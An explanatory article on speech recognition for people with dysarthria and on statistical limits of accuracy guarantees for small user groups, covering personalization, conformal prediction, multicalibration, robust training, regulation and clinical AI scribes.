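Apple offers features that require less setup. Siri has a "Listen for atypical speech" setting that the user only has to switch on, according to instructions from the British charity AbilityNet. Because the user doesn't have to record anything, the setting presumably makes a general adjustment rather than creating a personal model. Vocal Shortcuts, another iPhone feature, starts an action when the user says a word or phrase recorded in advance, according to AT&T's *Turning Vocal Shortcuts on and off*. It can't take dictation,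 but it could suit someone whose speech is consistent and very hard to understand, because the phone only has to match a few known sounds.

Personal recordings also raise privacy concerns, since a voice can identify someone and reveal an illness. Condado's recordings stay on his computer, while the German speaker's app sends audio to a remote server. Apple's *Improve Assistive Voice Features & Privacy* states that when the company collects interactions to improve these features, it may keep them for up to two years, and may keep some longer if its employees have reviewed them.

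### When the voice or the base model changes

A person's speech can change within a day. Colin Hughes, who has muscular dystrophy and tested Project Relate, writes in *Dictating with speech challenges* that his speech slurs when he is tired and that his ventilator and mask also affect it. A model trained only on recordings of his clearest speech might not recognize what he says when he is tired.

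Progressive diseases cause larger and lasting changes in speech. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) followed four people with ALS from the Euphonia collection. One went from mild to profound dysarthria in about a year. Models personalized on each person's early recordings made more and more errors as that person's speech declined.

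For two of the four, there were enough recordings to compare ways of updating the model. The researchers gave each person a fixed budget of phrases and measured WER at the most severe stage. The table shows how many percentage points each option took off WER compared with spending the whole budget on early recordings. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Recordings used for training | Person with 400 phrases | Person with 100 phrases |
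|---|---|---|
| Half the budget, all recent | 7 to 25 points | 9 to 13 points |
| Half early, half recent | 14 to 32 points | 10 to 15 points |
| Whole budget, all recent | 20 to 39 points | 16 to 20 points |

Recording thousands of phrases soon after an ALS diagnosis would do little to improve speech recognition later on. The most helpful recordings come from the stage when speaking takes the most effort. For one of the four speakers, a model trained on about 1,200 other people with speech disorders eventually did slightly better than the speaker's outdated personal model. Tomanek and colleagues suggest using such a shared model for people who can't record again.

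Giving the model examples when it is used might make updates easier, because replacing ten old recordings with ten new ones requires no training. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this on people whose speech was getting worse.

A personal model also has to be retrained when its base model is replaced, because a LoRA adapter fits only the parameters it was trained with. The settings that worked for the old model may not work for the new one. Muller and Roberts found that on the Mandarin recordings, Qwen3-ASR did best with adapters in the last third of the layers that process sound. For Whisper-small, that was the worst of the four placements they tried. On the English recordings, putting adapters in the first third of those layers in Qwen3-ASR raised CER by 9.9 points compared with no adaptation.

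The recordings and their transcripts remain usable with any base model, so a person who keeps copies doesn't have to read the phrases again. But someone still has to retrain the model and check that it transcribes that person's speech at least as accurately as the old one. The German speaker would have lost accuracy by switching from Whisper to the newer Qwen3-ASR, even with all 98.6 hours of recordings.

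## What can be guaranteed to users in small groups

An overall accuracy of 98% guarantees almost nothing to a group that makes up 0.5% of users, because the system could fail on every request from that group and still score 98%. Stronger guarantees exist, but most cover only groups that someone has identified in advance and collected data from. Many also concern how accurately a system reports its uncertainty rather than how often it is right.

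### From the average to the group

Let e be the average error, p the group's share of users and e_g the group's own error. Then

e = p × e_g + (1 − p) × (everyone else's error)

Everyone else's error can't be less than zero, so p × e_g can't be more than e. Dividing by p gives

e_g ≤ e/p

The group's error reaches this limit when the group suffers all the errors and nobody else suffers any. These are the limits for an average error of 2%:

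| Group's share of users | Highest possible error for the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 400%, which rules nothing out |

If a group makes up one in a thousand users, roughly the share of people who have dysarthria from cerebral palsy, the average error must be 0.01% or lower to guarantee that the group's error is at most 10%.

The same calculation applies to safety. If a model gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of all conversations, a group that has 0.5% of the conversations could get harmful answers in up to 20% of its own.

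The share p must be the group's share of whatever the developer averaged over. If the developer averaged over requests, p is the group's share of requests, which shrinks when its members stop using the system. If the test included nobody from the group, p is zero and the average sets no limit for the group.

### How many trials a small group needs

The alternative is to test the group directly. If a system fails a group at a true rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, about 3/n for all but very small tests.

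| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Drug regulators rely on this "rule of 3" when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups too, with n as the number of patients in the subgroup. A drug that caused no liver damage in 3,000 patients, 30 of them over 80, could still cause it in about 10% of patients over 80.

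A recognizer could perfectly transcribe all 21 severe recordings in the comparison by Moure and colleagues and still have a true failure rate of 13% on such speech. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 473 with one failure. A developer who picked users at random would need about 60,000 to find 300 from a group that makes up 0.5% of users, so in practice developers have to recruit members of a small group deliberately to test it.

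Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. A refusal to transcribe leaves the user no better off than a wrong transcript does, so a test that excludes refusals will overstate how well the service works.

### Many recordings from few people

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, but recordings from the same person are not. If a speech recognizer misidentifies someone's "s" sound, it will probably make the same error throughout their recordings.

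Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how much this matters. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. The ordinary version draws single utterances, but Liu and Peng drew whole blocks, such as everything one speaker said in a meeting, to keep related errors together.

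A simulation compared two speech recognizers with word error rates of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 utterances. A correct 95% interval should contain the true difference in about 95% of repetitions. When utterances came in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary method's intervals contained it 41% of the time, compared with 96% for the blockwise method. On real meeting recordings, 25,741 utterances formed 135 blocks, and the blockwise interval was about twice as wide as the ordinary one.

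A standard approximation converts correlated trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of recordings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. The formula predicts intervals 3.5 times as wide for blocks of 30, which closely matches what Liu and Peng found in their simulation. With the same correlation, 300 recordings from ten people give about as much information as 24 independent ones. If there are no failures in the 300 recordings, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 12%, rather than the 1% it would be if the recordings were independent.

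In the extreme case, a system either works for a person or doesn't, so further recordings from that person add no information. A system that worked for all four severely affected speakers in TORGO could still fail for up to 53% of similarly affected people.

### Combinations of traits

People belong to several groups at once, and a system may work for older speakers and for Nigerian speakers but not for older Nigerian speakers with dysarthria. Five medical conditions, four levels of severity, ten varieties of English and three age bands make 600 combinations. Testing each combination with 300 independent trials would take 180,000 trials. About 30 of the 600 resulting upper limits could still be too low by chance, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

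Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, show how quickly sample sizes shrink as groups are defined more narrowly. Of the 5,000 patients with diabetes in their test set, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients. Analysts tend to leave such groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", which leaves the system's performance for each group unknown.

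Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate every group's result with one regression, which uses data from other groups that share a trait. If a recognizer's error is 20 points higher for people with dysarthria and 5 points higher for Nigerian speakers, the first estimate for Nigerian speakers with dysarthria is 25 points higher. The regression can depart from that sum only when there is enough data to justify it. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, this was considerably more accurate than measuring each small group alone. However, if a group has only a handful of members and its results are much worse than its separate traits suggest, the regression may make those results look better than they are, and these are the cases an auditor most needs to find.

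### Prediction sets for groups named in advance

Conformal prediction has a model give a range or set of answers instead of a single one. However poor the model is, the method mathematically guarantees that the range or set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. For example, a voice assistant that can't tell two commands apart would return both.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to put a range around a predicted number, such as a fall in blood pressure. The developer trains a model on part of the data, then measures its errors on n held-out examples and sorts them from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the developer takes the error in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and extends every prediction by that amount in both directions. A new patient's error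 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the range contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The only assumption about the data is that new patients resemble the held-out ones.

The 95% is again an average. As Barber and colleagues point out, a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none under 25. By the e/p rule, this can happen whenever patients under 25 make up at most 5% of the total.

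The developer can fix this by repeating the calculation within each group, using only that group's held-out examples. Each group then gets its own 95% guarantee, but only if the developer knows who belongs to it and has enough examples. The calculation uses the largest error when there are 19 examples, but with 18 it would need a 19th error that doesn't exist, so the range becomes infinitely wide. The six Hispanic women over 80 would therefore get a range that always includes the right answer but gives them no information.

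Nineteen examples is also a bare minimum. Coverage then averages 95% over all the sets of 19 that the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one, and there is a 14% chance that its real coverage is below 90%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), which handles overlapping groups, proves that the typical deviation from the promised coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per group, so quadrupling a group's examples halves the deviation. The paper notes that no method can improve on this rate. In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), one bound on the shortfall in coverage is inversely proportional to the group's size, so it is ten times as large for a group a tenth the size.

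Even a valid guarantee may be of little use to the people it covers. A home assistant could achieve 95% coverage for both a typical speaker and someone with severe dysarthria by returning one command for the first and a list of twelve for the second, who would still have to pick from the list.

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that protecting the hardest group can enlarge the prediction sets for all patients and may require sensitive information about them. For each case, their method draws on other cases where the model behaves similarly. In their experiments, this narrowed the differences in coverage between groups, but they proved only the usual guarantee of average coverage.

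### Why the same promise can't cover every individual

Patients would rather have a guarantee for themselves than for a group, but no useful individual guarantee is possible without assumptions about the data. No held-out patient has exactly the same age, history and test results as a new patient, so the data can't rule out that the new patient is an exception. A method that had to be right 95% of the time for every possible patient would need ranges of infinite average length. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman, before Barber and colleagues studied it.

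Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would work: 95% coverage for every group above a minimum size, without naming the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to limit misses to 5% × δ of all patients, where δ is the minimum group size as a share of all patients. By the e/p rule, the system then misses at most 5% of any group that large. For groups of 10%, this requires 99.5% coverage overall. For groups of 0.5%, it requires 99.975%, or at most one miss in 4,000 patients, and the sorting method needs at least 3,999 held-out examples to give a finite range.

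Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this, as measured by the average width of the ranges. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every group, including ones nobody would think of, such as the patients for whom the model happens to be wrong. Useful guarantees become possible when the developer restricts the groups to a limited list or to a simple rule, such as all patients within a certain distance of the new one. Someone with a rare speech disorder can therefore have a guarantee if a developer thinks of the disorder and collects data on it, but being one of the users is not enough.

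### Confidence that means the same for everyone

Calibration is a different guarantee, which requires a system's stated confidence to match its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, strengthened this to multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap.

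Suppose a voice assistant acts on a command when its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise asks the user to confirm. When its confidence is 90%, it is right 90% of the time for typical speakers but 60% of the time for speakers with dysarthria, so it often turns on the wrong appliance for them without asking. A multicalibrated assistant would lower its confidence in those cases to 60% for speakers with dysarthria and ask first. This prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't improve recognition, and these users now have to confirm almost every command.

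*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. If a developer chose a confidence threshold using English answers, it could let through many more wrong answers in other languages.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed a training method that starts from any predictor and repeatedly corrects its predictions where they are off for some group in a given collection. They proved that this need not reduce overall accuracy, unlike many other approaches to fairness. But the groups must be large enough, and the system must be able to recognize their members from the data it has. Protecting every conceivable group would require almost perfect predictions, which can't be learned from a small sample.

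Calibration within a protected group only guarantees that predictions are right on average. A bank could give everyone in a poor neighborhood the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the neighborhood's true average. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the neighborhood but unfair to the residents who would repay. Multicalibration helps those residents only if the collection of protected groups includes one that distinguishes them from their neighbors.

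In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a multicalibration algorithm that is part of hundreds of models in use at Meta. They say earlier methods were slow to catch on partly because practitioners had to specify the groups by hand and often struggled to do so. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to estimates of whether a language model's answer is reliable, with groups such as medical questions. Groups of questions are easier to define than groups of users, because a question's topic is visible in the prompt, while a user's disability usually isn't.

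### Training for groups that nobody has labeled

Before group DRO, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presented a form of robust training that needs no group labels, only a minimum group size, α. The method minimizes the highest average loss that reweighting the training data within a set limit can produce, rather than the ordinary average loss. The limit is loose enough to allow all the weight to go to any one group of size α or larger, so the minimized value is an upper bound on the average loss of every such group.

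In practice, training minimizes

average of (ℓ − η)², counting only examples with ℓ above η

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a threshold. The model gets no credit for improving on examples it already handles well, and large losses count disproportionately.

This works best when losses differ a lot between groups and little within them. It works badly for plain right-or-wrong errors. If a system always fails 2% of users and never fails the rest, the worst possible group of 5% contains all of the failed users plus another 3%, so its failure rate is 40%. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the failed users share a dialect or a disability, or have nothing in common. A real group of 5% might have a failure rate anywhere from zero to 40%, but the best available bound is 40% in every case. The bound that Hashimoto and colleagues use is looser and would allow 100% in this example,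 because their reweighting limit lets all the weight fall on the failed users.

The method also can't distinguish a rare group from bad data. A recording with the wrong transcript has a high loss no matter how good the recognizer is, and a recording of severe dysarthria has a high loss too. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise substantially loosens the bound and consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

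### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were also concerned with what happens when a company retrains a system on data from its own users. People whom the system serves badly tend to stop using it. They then supply less data, the next model serves them worse, and more of them leave. The paper models the number of users in a group as

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

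In an invented example, two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. A group's size levels off when as many people leave as arrive, at 1,000 divided by its error:

| Stage | Error, group A | Error, group B | Users, A | Users, B | B's share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 30% |
| After users leave | 10% | 50% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 17% | 17% |
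| After retraining on those users | 5% | 80% | 20,000 | 1,250 | 6% | 9% |

The average error falls from 30% to 9%, while group B's rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who watched only the average would see steady progress, partly because the people who had the most trouble had left.

A model can lose almost all of a group's users even if it serves every group about equally well at the start. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with the same size and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, small random differences between rounds were enough to drive away almost everyone in one group within 500 rounds. With robust training, accuracy for the smaller group stayed at about 80%.

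The researchers also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African American English and standard American English, and paid people to retype tweets with them. They used 1,000 responses about satisfaction and willingness to continue to simulate what would happen over time. For the African American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decrease for standard English. The researchers assigned the tweets to participants, who may not have spoken the dialect, and did not observe real users joining or leaving.

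In speech recognition, projects that recruit participants directly can interrupt this cycle because they can include people who tried a product once and gave up. Data from the product's own traffic can't show how well it would work for those people.

### What companies report about frontier models

Companies mostly present the headline results of their new models by task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores for computer use, robotics, knowledge work, academic reasoning and reading charts, among other things. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1, likewise describes progress in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. (A system card is the document in which a company describes how it tested a model and what it found.)

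A score for a task can't be converted into a limit for a group of users, because the e/p rule uses the group's share of the test. Experts wrote the questions in tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, so these tests include no users and a group's share is undefined.

Children are one group that does appear. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. This concerns what the model will do for them, not how often it interprets their requests correctly.

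OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that in its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies equally to small groups. A useful entry for someone with dysarthria would give the error rate for each level of severity, the numbers of speakers and recordings, and an upper limit on the error rate that accounts for having several recordings per speaker. It would also have to be redone for each new model, since the gaps between varieties of English shifted as models grew.

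### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring results by group. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that sufficiently represents the people the system is for. Their systems must be appropriately accurate, and the instructions must state that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for specific groups. The act sets no maximum error rate or gap between groups. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring and education, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices, so an ordinary chat assistant or dictation app usually falls outside it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

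The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to many consumer products and services, including smartphones, computers, banking and online shopping. A covered product that takes spoken input must also offer an alternative to speech. This gives a person with dysarthria another way to operate the device, which may matter more to them than a slightly lower error rate in speech recognition. The requirement does not give them a right to have the device understand their speech.

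In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies and businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with people who have speech disabilities. The standard for effective communication depends on the situation, and again it is not numerical. The duty falls on the clinic or shop that serves the person, which may know very little about how its supplier tested the speech recognizer.

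### Speech-to-text in the clinic

Many clinics now use AI "scribes" that record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the medical notes. A patient's medical record may therefore depend on speech recognition, even if the patient would never choose to dictate to a computer.

The University of Cincinnati's *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?* (2026) describes Nelly Elsayed's study of speech-to-text systems, which appeared in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in July 2026. The study lists worse performance on accented and disordered speech among five main risks, along with inconsistent consent, background noise, a lack of human review and unclear responsibility for errors. It reviews existing research and rules, so it contains no new error rates.

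In *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, Elsayed (2026) describes how an error spreads. A clinician in a hurry signs notes that look good enough. Later notes may copy the mistake, and other clinicians may base decisions on it. The clinician is legally responsible for the notes, but the supplier controls the model and its updates. Elsayed recommends that clinics test a system in their own rooms and on speech from people with speech disorders before adopting it, and that they offer a human scribe or manual notes when it isn't reliable for a patient.

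Direct measurements are scarce. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* describes a 2026 study by Draper, Leake and colleagues, who tested one AI scribe in a simulated British clinic. Error counts did not differ significantly between accents across 70 consultations. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference, because so few consultations were spread over several accents and five medical scenarios.

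For speech disorders, the researchers used public recordings that were not medical conversations and checked only the transcripts. The scribe recognized the speech of people with a cleft palate well, but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a person consistently leaves out or swaps certain sounds. The test covered five kinds of impairment, but not dysarthria.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in July 2026 that the accuracy of AI note-taking tools may be hard to verify and that policymakers need more information about the tools' performance. A single clinic can't supply much of this information, because few clinics have the 300 patients with dysarthria needed to show a failure rate below 1%. But many clinics buy the same model, and *SureMap* (2024) presents a method they could use to improve their estimates for small groups by sharing summary statistics. They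 would not have to exchange patient recordings, though each would still need to note which patients have a speech disorder.
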